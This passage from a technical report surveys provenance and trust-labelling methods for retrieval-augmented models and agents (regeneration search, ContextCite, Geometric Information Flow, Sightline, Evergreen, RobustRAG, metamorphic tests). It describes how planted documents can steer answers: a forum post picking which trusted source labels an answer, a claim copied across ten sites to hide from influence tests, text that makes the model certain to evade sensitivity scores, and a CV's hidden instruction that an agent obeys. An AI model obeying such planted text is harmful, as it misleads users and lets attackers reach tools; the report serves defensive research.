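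This is the min–max value of $rm + f$, because the search tests cut-offs to find the highest one at which the remaining sources still produce the answer. The search and the min–max rule agree as long as adding documents never makes the answer less likely, which is roughly the monotonicity that Lin and colleagues tested. The search also relies on this monotonicity when it stops following a line of labels as soon as one fails.

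If every document has its own label, the search can also find alternative sets of documents that support the same answer. In one test, Siddiqui and colleagues spread invented people's identity numbers and birth dates over several documents. A question might be answerable from documents A, B and C together, or from A and D. The search should then return both sets, which are the minimal witnesses of $abc + ad$. With 14 documents in the context, and so 16,384 possible sets, it returned exactly the right sets for 86% of the questions. When the researchers instead asked two Llama 2 models which documents they had used, the smaller model was right 2% of the time and the larger 13%.

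The results were weaker on ordinary prose. On paired reliable and unreliable news articles, a better label was possible for 647 questions, and the search found it for 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In 40 short agent conversations, the search improved the label in 17 and 19 of the 20 cases where this was possible, for the two models respectively. The regenerated answers there overlapped slightly more with the reference answers than the originals did.

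The label on the text remains correct even when the search makes a mistake. In 23% of the smaller model's upgrades on the news articles, the search had dropped a document the answer needed. The new answer may be worse, but it doesn't need that document's label because the model wrote it without seeing the document.

### Can untrusted text choose the sources?

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that this protection holds even against hostile documents, because software, not the model, controls what the second run receives. That is true once the search has selected the documents, but untrusted text can still affect the selection, because the search looks for documents that reproduce the original answer, which the model wrote after reading everything.

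With only two labels, an attacker can do limited damage. The model generates any answer labelled "trusted" from the trusted documents alone, so an attacker can't change its wording. An attacker can still affect whether the user gets a trusted answer by planting a page that changes the original answer. The search may then fail to reproduce that answer with trusted documents, which leaves the label low. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

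With more labels, an attacker may be able to choose between trusted sources. Suppose the maker's manual allows 10 bar, a regulator's notice sets a limit of 8 bar, and each publisher has its own label. A forum post that agrees with the manual leads the model to answer "yes". The search finds that the manual alone makes "yes" likely, drops the notice, and returns "yes" under the maker's label. If the post had agreed with the notice, the user might have received "no" under the regulator's label. Either answer comes from a trusted publisher, but an untrusted post determines which one the user receives. This violates the earlier integrity condition, $A(t, u) = A(t, u')$.

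Fixing the label in advance avoids this. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that an operator who knows which label an answer needs can skip the search and retrieve only documents that qualify. The restriction has to apply before the retriever picks its top ten, because planted pages could otherwise push the manual out of the list. An operator who doesn't know the required label can run the model once per trust level and show all the answers with their labels. The technician would see one answer based on only the register and the manual, so the forum post couldn't affect it, and another based on all three sources. Secure multi-execution, an older technique from computer security, does the same for ordinary programs.

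### Removing sources and measuring the effect

If the operator wants to keep the original answer, the remaining choice is to estimate which sources influenced it and drop the labels of the others. The obvious way to estimate a source's influence is to remove it and measure how much less likely the model becomes to produce that answer.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, before their attention-based method AT2, removes random groups of sources instead of one at a time. It records the probability $p$ of the original answer after each removal and fits the linear model

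$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the influence estimate for source $i$. The fitting method, called lasso, penalises large weights and sets many small ones to exactly 0, which suits contexts where most sources don't matter.

Removing sources one at a time understates their influence when they are redundant. Suppose two documents give the same pressure limit. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 if it sees at least one of them and 0.05 if it sees neither. Removing either document leaves the probability at 0.95, so each has a measured influence of zero, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.90.

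The pump answer has the same problem, even though none of its sources are copies. If the model follows $rm + f$, removing any one source leaves the answer unchanged. All three sources therefore have zero influence, and a system that dropped the labels of zero-influence sources would leave the answer with no label.

Random removals detect the two documents because some runs leave out both. If each document is present half the time, a linear model fitted to the probabilities without the lasso penalty gives each document a weight of 0.45. The weights add up to 0.90, the correct effect of removing both, but each overstates the effect of removing only one.

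More copies make this harder. With $k$ copies, each has weight $0.9 / 2^{k-1}$, which is 0.225 for three copies but about 0.002 for ten. There is about a 3% chance that at least one of 32 random removals leaves out all ten copies. An attacker who publishes the same claim on ten websites can therefore hide it from this test, unless the operator recognises the copies and removes them together.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that removing one copy of a duplicated source doesn't change the output if the output depends only on whether at least one copy remains. They also measured how well several methods distinguish a source that the output used from an irrelevant distractor, using AUROC, the probability that a method ranks the used source higher (50% is chance). When they added two more copies of the used source, the score for removing one source at a time fell from 93–97%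 to 54–69%, depending on the model. ContextCite scored 65–90% with the copies present.

### Measuring sensitivity

An alternative to removing a source is to change it slightly. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Geometric Information Flow, which starts from the vectors that represent a source's words inside the model. If a little random noise $U$ were added to those vectors and the model's next word, $Y$, revealed a lot about that noise, the source would have a strong influence on the word.

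The amount revealed is the mutual information $I(U; Y)$, which is too expensive to calculate exactly. If the noise has variance $\tau$ in every direction, then

$$I(U; Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det(I + \tau M) + o(\tau).$$

The matrix $M$ describes how strongly noise in each direction changes the probabilities of the next word, and $I$ on the right is the identity matrix. The last term is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\tau$ as the noise shrinks. Štorek and colleagues proved this bound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

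Calculating $M$ would require thousands of backward passes through the model, which work back from the output to find how it depends on the input. The system instead estimates the sum of the matrix's diagonal from a few random probes. On a small model where the exact calculation was feasible, even the roughest setting ranked the words of the context in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

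In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of \$200,000, and the agent obeys. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's own criteria and 16 from everything else. These figures describe the effect of very small changes, so they don't measure how much of the decision the applicant controlled.

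Štorek and colleagues tested the method on runs of six open-weight models across three benchmarks of attacks and privacy leaks. They checked whether planted or private text ranked higher in runs where the agent did something wrong than in runs where it didn't. The average AUROC was 80–91%, depending on how many of the top-ranked words they counted. When GPT-5.5 was asked to pick out the influential words itself, it reached 73–87% at about nine times the cost. Unlike an operator, the researchers knew which words were planted.

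In practice, another language model would have to judge whether the influence was harmful. Showing this judge only the most influential passage, instead of the whole run, reduced the number of tokens by 63–73% on the two prompt-injection benchmarks. When the judge saw one to three passages, its detection scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times its scores when it read the whole run.

The method's main weakness appears when the model gives its answer a probability near 1. If only two next words are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, sensitivity is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds but about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. A document that determines the answer can therefore score as low as one that had no effect on it. Xu and colleagues built a tiny model in which changing the input reverses the answer, although the answer's sensitivity at the original input is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$.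 In their tests, the method's AUROC on the most confident fifth of outputs was 63–75%, against 91–96% for Sightline.

An attacker could exploit this by writing text that makes the model certain. The proven bound doesn't prevent this, because it covers only very small changes to an existing document, and an attacker can replace whole sentences.

### Learning which attention patterns matter

Sightline goes back to attention weights, which don't shrink when the model is confident. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and answer and measures how much each head attends to each source while producing the answer. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per source. A logistic regression, trained on cases where the right answer is known, converts them into a score for whether the answer used the source.

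A source counts as used if the output visibly reflects its content or a decision that depends on it. Three language models from different companies made most of these judgements and discussed the cases where they disagreed. The researchers also planted unique names and numbers in some sources. Sightline detected all 476 cases where the output repeated one of them word for word.

To limit missed sources, Xu and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose they have 999 programs for calibration and accept a miss rate of 1%. They pick one used source at random from each program, sort the 999 scores and put the threshold at the tenth lowest. If a new program comes from the same population, the score of a used source picked at random from it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. So the probability that this score falls below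 the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

In tests on programs from 2,103 families of software projects, this setting missed about 1% of the used sources and removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels. The best competing method on each model removed 22–38%. But only 12–14% of the inputs in these programs had unnecessary labels, so Sightline removed roughly five to nine of every hundred labels.

Xu and colleagues also replayed 120 steps of an agent under attack on AgentDojo. With an accepted miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy like FIDES's still blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but with only 34 calls the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, and the attacks were not designed to evade Sightline.

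The 1% guarantee assumes that future calls resemble the calibration calls, and an attacker can look for documents that break this assumption. Xu and colleagues prove that a source's content can decide the output even when the model gives that source almost no attention. They found no such case among 11,746 used sources on Qwen3-8B, but those sources came from ordinary programs.

### Choosing between the methods

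| Method | Guarantee | Extra work per answer | Opening for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most restrictive label | The label covers every source in the context | Almost none | Plant an untrusted page to lower the label |
| Regeneration | The new text comes only from the selected sources | One check for each label tried, and a second answer | Affect the selection, or block a better label |
| ContextCite | No limit on missed sources | 32 runs with sources removed | Repeat a claim in many documents |
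| Geometric Information Flow | A bound for very small changes to a source | Several forward and backward passes | Make the model certain |
| Sightline | A limit on the average miss rate, for calls like those used in calibration | One pass, 0.12–0.20 seconds | Find text that changes the answer but scores low |

In the timings by Xu and colleagues, ContextCite and similar methods took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as Sightline, and Geometric Information Flow took 7 to 14 times as long. Recording the attention while the model writes its answer adds only about 2% to the time. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", regeneration needs only one check of the old answer and one new answer, but with a separate label for every document, the number of checks can grow exponentially.

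An operator should probably care more about the kind of error each method makes than about the resources it uses. Giving an answer the most restrictive label among its sources can rate it too low, which blocks a harmless action or discourages a reader from believing a good answer. Influence estimates can make a label too high, so that an attacker's text reaches a payment tool as trusted data. These estimates are well suited to investigating past answers and deciding which documents a person should check first. If an answer can trigger an action that is hard to undo, the operator needs the most restrictive label, or an answer generated from sources that someone selected in advance.

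### Why not multiply influence by trust?

It is tempting to turn influence estimates into shares, multiply each share by the source's trust value and add up the results. Suppose a forum post persuades the model that the pump may *not* run at 10 bar, against the register and the manual. The post has an influence share of 20%, and the other two have 40% each because the model took the pump's name, the housing and most of the wording from them. The score is

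$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.74.$$

The false answer gets most of its score from the two documents that contradict it. This is another case of dilution, because a document can influence an answer without supporting it.

The calculation also ignores joint use. An answer that needs both the register and the manual would score 0.85 if each had half the influence, instead of 0.72. The documents' shares always add up to 1, even when the model answered mostly from its training data.

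A safer use of an influence estimate is to suggest which sources to keep. Siddiqui and colleagues note that other influence estimates could replace the one in their search. For example, the system could use Sightline to pick out the register and the manual, then generate the answer again from those two and calculate the trust value from them. Untrusted text could still affect which sources are picked, as it can in any search that starts from the original answer. But if the estimate wrongly leaves out a source, the new answer is generated without it, so the answer never gets a higher label than the documents used to generate it.

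## Arranging the pipeline so that the algebra still applies

The label on a whole answer has to be conservative because the model read several sources at once and nobody can record how it combined them. A pipeline can avoid this by never using the model to combine sources. The model reads one small piece of text at a time and answers a narrow question about it, such as "What pressure limit does this page give?" or "Does this review complain about the service?" Software stores each answer as a table row with the provenance token of the text behind it. A database query then joins, counts or compares the rows, and the provenance of this last step is exact.

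The model can still misread a text. But a misreading then affects one row, and a person can check that row against one passage.

### Checking a summary with a query

*EVERGREEN* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to summaries of large tables. Companies have language models summarise thousands of customer reviews, and a summary may claim that most reviews are positive when they aren't. The reviews often don't fit into a model's context, and even when they do, models are unreliable at counting.

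Evergreen uses a model to split the summary into separate claims and write a database query for each. One claim in the tests was that all McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service. Its query uses a model to decide whether each review complains about poor service. Ordinary database operations, rather than a model, then count the complaints at each location and test whether every count is at least two. The model that writes the query receives the table's column names but not the reviews.

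### "Some", "all" and "at least k"

Evergreen justifies each verdict with citations, which Lee and colleagues derive from semiring provenance for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". Each record $t$ has two tokens, as in Grädel and Tannen's treatment of negation. The token $p_t$ means that the record meets the claim's condition, and $\bar p_t$ means that it doesn't. The model's judgement sets one of them to 0.

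For "some", any one record is enough, so the tokens are added. For "all", every record is needed, so they are multiplied. For "at least $k$", any $k$ records together are enough, which gives a sum over all sets $W$ of $k$ records:

$$\sum_{|W| = k}\ \prod_{t \in W} p_t.$$

A false claim has the polynomial 0, which explains nothing. Evergreen therefore uses the provenance of the claim's negation, which is true. In the table, $S$ is the set of records that meet the condition:

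| Claim | Provenance if true | Provenance if false |
|---|---|---|
| Some record meets it | $\sum_{t \in S} p_t$ | $\prod_{t} \bar p_t$ |
| All records meet it | $\prod_{t} p_t$ | $\sum_{t \notin S} \bar p_t$ |
| At least $k$ meet it | Sum over all sets of $k$ records in $S$ | $\prod_{t \in S} p_t \prod_{t \notin S} \bar p_t$ |
| Exactly $k$ meet it | $\prod_{t \in S} p_t \prod_{t \notin S} \bar p_t$ | $\prod_{t \in S} p_t \prod_{t \notin S} \bar p_t$ |

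Grädel and Tannen use a small example to show how to calculate confidence in a claim. Three points $a$, $b$ and $c$ have arrows between some of them, and a point is dominant if it has an arrow to every other point and receives none back. The claim is that no point is dominant, and both present and missing arrows can count as evidence for it. The only evidence against $b$ being dominant is the arrow from $a$ to $b$, with confidence 0.9. The evidence against $a$ is the missing arrow from $a$ to $c$ (0.6) and the arrow from $b$ to $a$ (0.2). The evidence against $c$ is a missing arrow that they take for granted, with confidence 1. The claim requires evidence against all three points, and the strongest piece against each is enough, so the product-with-maximum rule gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54.

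Suppose a claim needs at least two complaints, and three reviews, with trust values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, each contain one. The polynomial is $ab + ac + bc$, and its min–max value is 0.8, the second-highest trust value. In general, the min–max value of "at least $k$" is the $k$-th highest trust value among the matching records. With $k = 2$, a single forged document can't raise the result above the value of the best genuine one, whereas under "some" it can set the result alone.

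A copied review can satisfy the "at least two" requirement without adding evidence. If the second review is a copy of the first, replacing its token with that of its root turns $ab$ into $a^2$, which has the same min–max value as $a$. The query therefore has to count distinct evidence roots rather than records.

### One term instead of the whole polynomial

Evergreen doesn't compute the full polynomial. For a "some" claim, it stops at the first review that meets the condition and cites only that one. To find such a review early, it sorts the reviews by how relevant they seem to the claim.

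One term is enough to justify a verdict but not to calculate its trust value. The first matching review may have a trust value of 0.3 when a later one has 0.9, so the citation gives only a lower bound under min–max or the product-with-maximum rule. Sorting the reviews by trust value instead would fix this, since the first $k$ matches would then be the most trusted, but finding a match would probably take more model calls.

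To check an "all" claim, Evergreen judges reviews in random order and may stop early if the statistics are clear enough. It uses confidence sequences, which are error ranges that remain valid however often one checks them. In the tests, it accepted an "all" claim once it was 95% confident that at least 95% of the records complied. With 1,609 reviews, that could leave as many as 80 exceptions. When Evergreen stops early, its citations cover only the reviews it sampled, so a trust value calculated from them may be too high.

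Judging every record can also lead to a wrong verdict. One claim in the tests was that none of a restaurant's 1,609 reviews mention vegan options. A model that wrongly flags one review in 200 as mentioning them will flag about eight, and a single flag refutes the claim. This seems to have happened with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Evergreen correctly accepted the claim when it judged only some of the reviews, but rejected it when it judged them all.

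The values of negative tokens need care for the same reason. The provenance of the vegan claim is a product of 1,609 of them. Giving each token the model's overall accuracy, say 0.99, would make the product less than one in a million. Each value should instead be the probability that a "no" from the model is correct. If one review in 1,000 mentions vegan options and the model misses 5% of those, a "no" is wrong about once in 20,000 cases. The product is then about 0.92, if the errors are independent.

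### Accuracy and cost

Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims about restaurant reviews and customer-support conversations, in tables of about 1,200 to 3,200 records. Half of the claims were true. The F1 score in the table combines how many of the rejected claims were really false with how many of the false claims the system rejected:

| Method | Model | F1 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
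| One model reads as many records as fit | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | \$0.95 |
| An agent searches the records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | \$2.84 |
| A model writes and runs its own programs | Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | \$1.29 |
| Evergreen, every record judged | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | \$15.88 |
| Evergreen with shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | \$5.05 |
| Evergreen with shortcuts | Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | \$0.18 |

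Stronger models have since appeared, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores. A cheap model that judged one record at a time did better than expensive models that had to do both the reading and the counting. In an experiment with Haiku, early stopping reduced the cost most. Without it, Evergreen cost 9.5 times as much on the claims where early stopping applies.

With Opus, Evergreen gave the right verdict on 30 of the 32 claims. It had trouble with close rankings and exact counts, such as the claim that 776 customers complained about drivers' behaviour. A single misjudged conversation can change that count to 777. Lee and colleagues attribute all of Evergreen's errors to misjudged records. About 94% of the facts Evergreen cited were correct with Opus, and 82% with Haiku.

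The reference answers came from handwritten queries of the same kind, with three stronger models voting on each record. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a more expensive version of Evergreen, and can't show when such queries misrepresent a claim. The individual judgements were checked with reassuring results, as one of the researchers labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' votes and agreed with the models on 98.1%.

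### Policies inside the database

Evergreen explains a result after computing it, whereas Data Flow Control, by Summers and Wu, stops a database from returning results that violate a policy. Their main example is an agent that goes through a user's receipts and enters business expenses for a tax return. One policy requires every expense to derive from an existing receipt with the same number, so the agent can't invent a purchase. Another limits the deductible share of a meal to 50%. A third lets ordinary users see only results that combine the receipts of at least two people. When a row violates a policy, the database can drop the row, call a function to repair it, or cancel the query.

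Policy writers don't know which queries an agent will send or how the database will run them. Data Flow Control therefore applies policies to the list of products in the multiplied-out polynomial, which doesn't depend on the query plan.

The software checks policies without building that list. For a policy on the largest amount behind each result, it adds a column of each row's amount to the source table and rewrites the query to carry that column along. When the rewritten query groups rows, it keeps the largest amount in each group, and a final filter tests the policy. Each intermediate row therefore carries one number instead of a polynomial. The method works for counts, sums, maxima and other summaries that form a semiring. It also works for sets of distinct values, so an operator could require at least two distinct evidence roots behind every answer.

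It should also work for trust values, because both the minimum and the product of trust values distribute over the maximum. A database could therefore carry trust values through a query in the same way, using the maximum with either the minimum or the product. Summers and Wu's account suggests otherwise. They say that the maximum of $x + y$, with $x$ from one table and $y$ from another, can't be calculated step by step, and they use a slower method for it. But addition also distributes over the maximum, since $a + \max(b, c) = \max(a + b, a + c)$.

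Summers and Wu measured the overhead on five database systems with a standard set of business queries and found that it was close to zero on average. In the detailed test on DuckDB, it stayed below 10% for every query but one, in which the software had to replace a check for a matching row with a full join. Recording the provenance first and checking it afterwards slowed the worst queries by 2,000% to 75,000%. All these measurements used one simple policy that every row passed. Large numbers of policies needn't add overhead if they follow a template. If a million users each set a minimum number of people their data must be mixed with, the database only has to check the highest minimum.

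The method covers only monotonic queries, in which adding rows never removes a result. It can't yet enforce a policy on a recursive query, or on a query for pumps that are *not* on a recall list. It also checks one query at a time, so an agent could still combine two permitted results into something a policy would have blocked.

### One answer per document

Free text often has no tables to query. RobustRAG introduced a simpler way to keep documents apart. The model answers the question from each retrieved document separately, and software combines the answers. A planted document then controls one answer instead of influencing the whole context.

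The simplest aggregation is a vote, and its certificate is easy to derive. Let the leading answer have $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, and suppose an attacker can replace at most $c$ of the retrieved documents. In the worst case, all $c$ had voted for the leader and now vote for the runner-up. The leader still wins if

$$v_1 - v_2 > 2c.$$

If this holds, nothing the attacker writes in those $c$ documents can change the result. This is the integrity condition from the start of the report, with a limit on how many documents are untrusted. With five documents, the result needs a margin of at least three votes to withstand one replacement and a unanimous vote to withstand two, and it cannot withstand three.

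The limit applies to what the retriever returns, not to the index. Li and colleagues describe RobustRAG's guarantee as covering bounded corruption of the retrieved documents. ReliabilityRAG, a successor, looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another, and its guarantee also depends on conditions on corruption and consistency. In Li and colleagues' tests, three coordinated passages often took three of the top five places, which violates any such condition.

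Those tests, described earlier, included simplified versions of both methods. When at least one planted passage reached the model, the attack succeeded against either method 51.2% of the time, compared with 57.6% without a defence. Even on questions without planted passages, the methods reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. These results don't contradict the certificates, but they show how little protection is left when the certificates' conditions fail.

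Answering separately also fails on the pump question. Neither the register nor the manual yields an answer alone, but the forum post does, so its answer wins the vote unopposed even though a stranger wrote it.

PRA-RAG, another successor, has the model answer from random subsets of the passages and combines the answers by the geometry of their embeddings. Its guarantee again depends on assumptions about the attack. Subsets allow the model to read documents together, but a larger subset is more likely to include a planted document. If two of ten documents are planted, 80% of single documents are clean, but only 62% of pairs and 47% of groups of three. A method that needs most of its answers to come from clean text could use pairs here but not groups of three. Even pairs help little with the pump, because if the retriever returns ten documents, only one of the 45 possible pairs contains both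 the register and the manual, while nine contain the forum post.

### Facts that carry their derivations

A join finds the useful pair directly, as long as someone has turned the documents into facts. In *PAGR*, Wang and Wu (2026) propose a retrieval system built on such facts, which it sorts into three kinds. A base fact has direct evidence in a source, and a derived fact follows from base facts by fixed rules. Everything else, including whatever a language model or an embedding suggests, is a hypothesis. The system certifies only base and derived facts, and it provides a derivation for each derived fact. A simple program can check a derivation in time proportional to the derivation's length.

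Wang and Wu prove that no change to the learned parts of the system can add an uncertified fact to the certified results, because the system adds a fact to those results only after checking its derivation. An engineer can therefore replace the embeddings, the ranking or the language model without rechecking this guarantee. They also prove that the search can miss a certified fact for only three reasons: it started in the wrong place, it stopped too soon, or the path to the fact used a sequence of relations that the operator had not allowed. Each has its own remedy, such as starting from more places or following longer paths.

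The theorem covers which facts count as certified, not which of them the system returns. Suppose a recall notice for the pump is a certified fact, but an attacker floods the index with pages that push it out of the search results. The answer is then wrong even though every fact the model receives is certified. The theorem also doesn't cover what the language model writes from those facts.

None of the design's benefits have been tested. Wang and Wu call their paper "entirely theoretical" and list better retrieval and fewer unsupported statements as hypotheses for future experiments. They expect the main barrier to using the design to be the work of defining the types of fact and the rules.

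Wang and Wu's most useful idea for a practical pipeline is probably the distinction between extraction and attestation. Extraction means a model has classified a passage as stating a fact. Attestation means the passage does state it, which anyone can check by rereading the passage. In PAGR, a model may propose a base fact, but the fact must pass an independent check before it is admitted. That check might be a second model, a person, or a test that the value has the right type. Wang and Wu recommend publishing the check's error rate, since every guarantee about the truth of certified facts depends on it.

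### The pump with a join

For the pump, the operator defines three tables before the model reads anything. One lists pumps and their housings, another lists housings and their pressure limits, and the third lists the pressures that forum users claim a pump can take. The model then reads each document in a separate call and fills in rows:

| Document | Extracted row | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Register | This pump has housing H | $r\,e_r$ |
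| Manual | Housing H has a limit above 10 bar | $m\,e_m$ |
| Forum post | This pump may run at 10 bar | $f\,e_f$ |

Software attaches the tokens, so the model can't change them. The tokens $e_r$, $e_m$ and $e_f$ stand for the model having read each document correctly, as the token for an unreliable scanning program did earlier. The query joins the first two tables on the housing, compares the limit with 10 bar, and merges the result with the forum claims. If $j$ stands for the housing names having been matched correctly, the answer's polynomial is

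$$r\,e_r\,m\,e_m\,j + f\,e_f.$$

Suppose each reading is correct with probability 0.98 and the match with probability 0.95, all independently. The derivation from the register and the manual then has probability 0.72 × 0.98² × 0.95, or about 0.657, and the one from the post has probability 0.294. At least one holds with probability 0.758, compared with 0.804 when the reading was assumed to be perfect. The min–max value is still 0.8, because the manual still has the lowest value in the better derivation.

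This arrangement also restores the integrity check. The call that reads the forum post receives no other source, so instructions hidden in the post can affect only rows with the token $f$. Setting $f$ to 0 leaves $r\,e_r\,m\,e_m\,j$, and the query still returns "yes". If the post contains a claim that the pump may *not* run at 10 bar, the query can return that as a separate answer with its own polynomial, and the technician sees both answers. A template should print the result, because a model asked to write it up would read all the rows together again.

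The operator should also store the extracted rows, because a model may read the same page differently next time. One can change a trust value and re-evaluate the polynomial without rerunning the query only if the rows stay the same. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) studies a related problem in agents' memories, where a model decides which of two contradictory facts to keep. It proves, within a formal model of database operations, that repeating the decision is guaranteed to give the same result only if the system logs the model's verdicts.

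### Errors that remain

Suppose the manual gives a limit of 16 bar for cold water and 8 bar for water above 60 °C, and the model extracts only the 16. The sources and the join are correct, but the answer is wrong for hot water. A second reading may catch the error, though this is less likely if the same model does it, since Bara found that a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same text. Adding a temperature column would help more, because the model would have to look for that condition. But the operator has to know in advance that temperature matters.

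Matching errors are harder to find. The register may list the pump as "H-40", while the manual has separate entries for "H 40" and "H-40S". An exact comparison finds no match, and the answer loses its best derivation. A looser comparison may pick the wrong entry, so that the answer describes a different pump even though every row is faithful to its document. Someone has to check the match itself, because checking each row against its document won't catch this error. The token $j$ at least records the match, and setting $j$ to 0 shows which answers depend on it.

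Some passages can't be interpreted alone. A manual might state that older housings have the same limits as in the previous edition, unless a service bulletin changes them. The model can't extract a row from that sentence without reading the other two documents. The operator can have the model read all three in one call and label the resulting row with the product of their tokens. Information-flow systems use the same cautious labelling, but apply it to the whole context instead of one small call. The record no longer shows how the model combined the three documents, but the join with the register is still exact, and the forum post is still excluded.

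Other questions can't be split up. If the technician asks whether forty incident reports point to a common design fault, the evidence may lie in small similarities that nobody thought to make into columns. The model then has to read the reports together, so the product covers all forty.

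## Checking a trust calculation before relying on it

A pipeline can record provenance exactly and still produce the wrong trust value, for example by counting a copy as a new source or reusing a value from before a correction. Operators can rarely look up the right value, but they often know how a change in the sources should affect it, and can test whether the calculated value responds that way.

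Software engineers use metamorphic testing to check a program by changing its input and comparing the new output with the old one. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, apply it to RAG by changing the documents. For example, adding an off-topic sentence should leave the answer unchanged, while updating a fact should alter it. Trust values allow a stricter test, because we can use the algebra to calculate what the new value should be.

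### Seven changes to the pump example

The operator saves the documents, the extracted rows, the record and the trust values, and runs the same question several times to see how much the output varies when nothing has changed. They then change one thing at a time and compare each result with a prediction they wrote down beforehand. They rerun the whole pipeline after each change because re-evaluating only the formula would miss mistakes in retrieval and extraction.

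The table gives the predictions for $rm + f$ with the usual values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The irrelevant documents are the pages about paint and warranty. The probability column assumes that the system maps copies to their root. The last column gives influence, measured by removing one source at a time, for a model that answers "yes" exactly when the record still has a derivation.

| Change | Minimum over everything | Min–max | Mean | Independent probability | Influence estimate |
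|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.804 | 0 for every source |
| Copy the post | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.804 | 0 for every source |
| Add two irrelevant documents at 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.804 | 0 for every source |
| Delete the register | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 | High for the post, 0 for the manual |
| Delete the post | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.72 | High for the register and the manual |
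| Regroup the steps | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.804 | 0 for every source |
| Reorder the context | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.804 | 0 for every source |
| Correct the manual's value to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.678 | 0 for every source |

Several deviations point to a particular fault:

| Deviation | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Copying the post raises the probability to 0.863 | The system treats the copy as independent |
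| Irrelevant documents raise min–max to 0.9 | The record lists every retrieved document as alternative support |
| Deleting the register leaves min–max at 0.8 | The record omits that the manual needs the register, or the system reuses an old result |
| Regrouping changes the mean to 0.58 or 0.73 | The software divides at every merge |
| Reordering changes any of the first four values | The software averages in stages, or a model read several documents together when it extracted the rows |
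| Correcting the manual's value leaves the probability at 0.804 | Some program still uses the old value |

Copying the post or adding padding changes the mean even if the software calculates it correctly. Passing the test therefore shows only that the program computes a mean, not that a mean is the right rule.

Each source appears only once in the pump's record, so the faulty probability rule that counts a shared source twice would pass a test on it. The operator also needs a test question with a record like $rm + rf$, whose probability should be 0.774 however the software writes the expression.

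The correction test should cover every stored result that used the manual. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) presents a system that records such dependencies for AI agents and tests it in a small simulation. After a policy change, the system found the affected work and repeated 3 tasks, while a full rerun repeated 18. Both methods left the results up to date.

### The same changes applied to a model

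A real model may not match the last column. The trust calculation can still be correct, but it then describes the record rather than what the model did.

Kim and colleagues made 11 types of change to five question sets, producing 28,500 altered cases. The system broke the expected relation in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases, depending on the question set and on whether they altered the documents or the retrieved text. Changing only where software cuts documents into passages caused failures in 7.3% to 11.0% of cases. By default the retriever returned only one passage, which probably made the system more fragile.

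Comparing answers before and after a change detected wrong answers with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00, while the best of four standard quality scores reached 0.57. But Kim and colleagues had kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the change, so matching the old answer was nearly the same as being correct. An operator wouldn't have that advantage.

Adding a statement that contradicts the documents produced the highest failure rates, up to 27.6%. Kim and colleagues count it as a failure if the answer neither changes nor mentions the conflict. But a protected answer should not change when the statement comes from an untrusted source. Whoever writes the test therefore has to decide which sources may change the answer before defining a failure.

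*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) applied a version of the copying test to twelve models. Each of 100 scenarios had five pages about an invented claim that all traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of the scenarios. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 5% or fewer and still accepted 79% to 100% of matching claims backed by independent records.

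Some of the models' good results came from the tone of the original source. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which page cited which, just three models clearly distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. The worst performer was still wrong in 22 of 30 scenarios when given the citation graph, but in none when given the conclusion about the sources. This is a good reason to have software work out which sources are independent and pass the model only the result.

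Irrelevant text can also raise a model's stated confidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on two small models and found that their stated confidence rose when two irrelevant passages were placed beside the one that contained the answer.

### Calibration

On the credence reading, a trust value should match how often answers with that value are right. Among answers scored 0.8, about 80% should be right. To check this, an operator needs a set of past answers that someone has verified. Suppose there are 200:

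| Trust value | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 41 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between trust value and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.04.$$

Most of the error comes from the last group, where the values are too high. The middle group looks fine, but 41 correct answers out of 50 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 0.69 to 0.90, so a serious check needs more answers.

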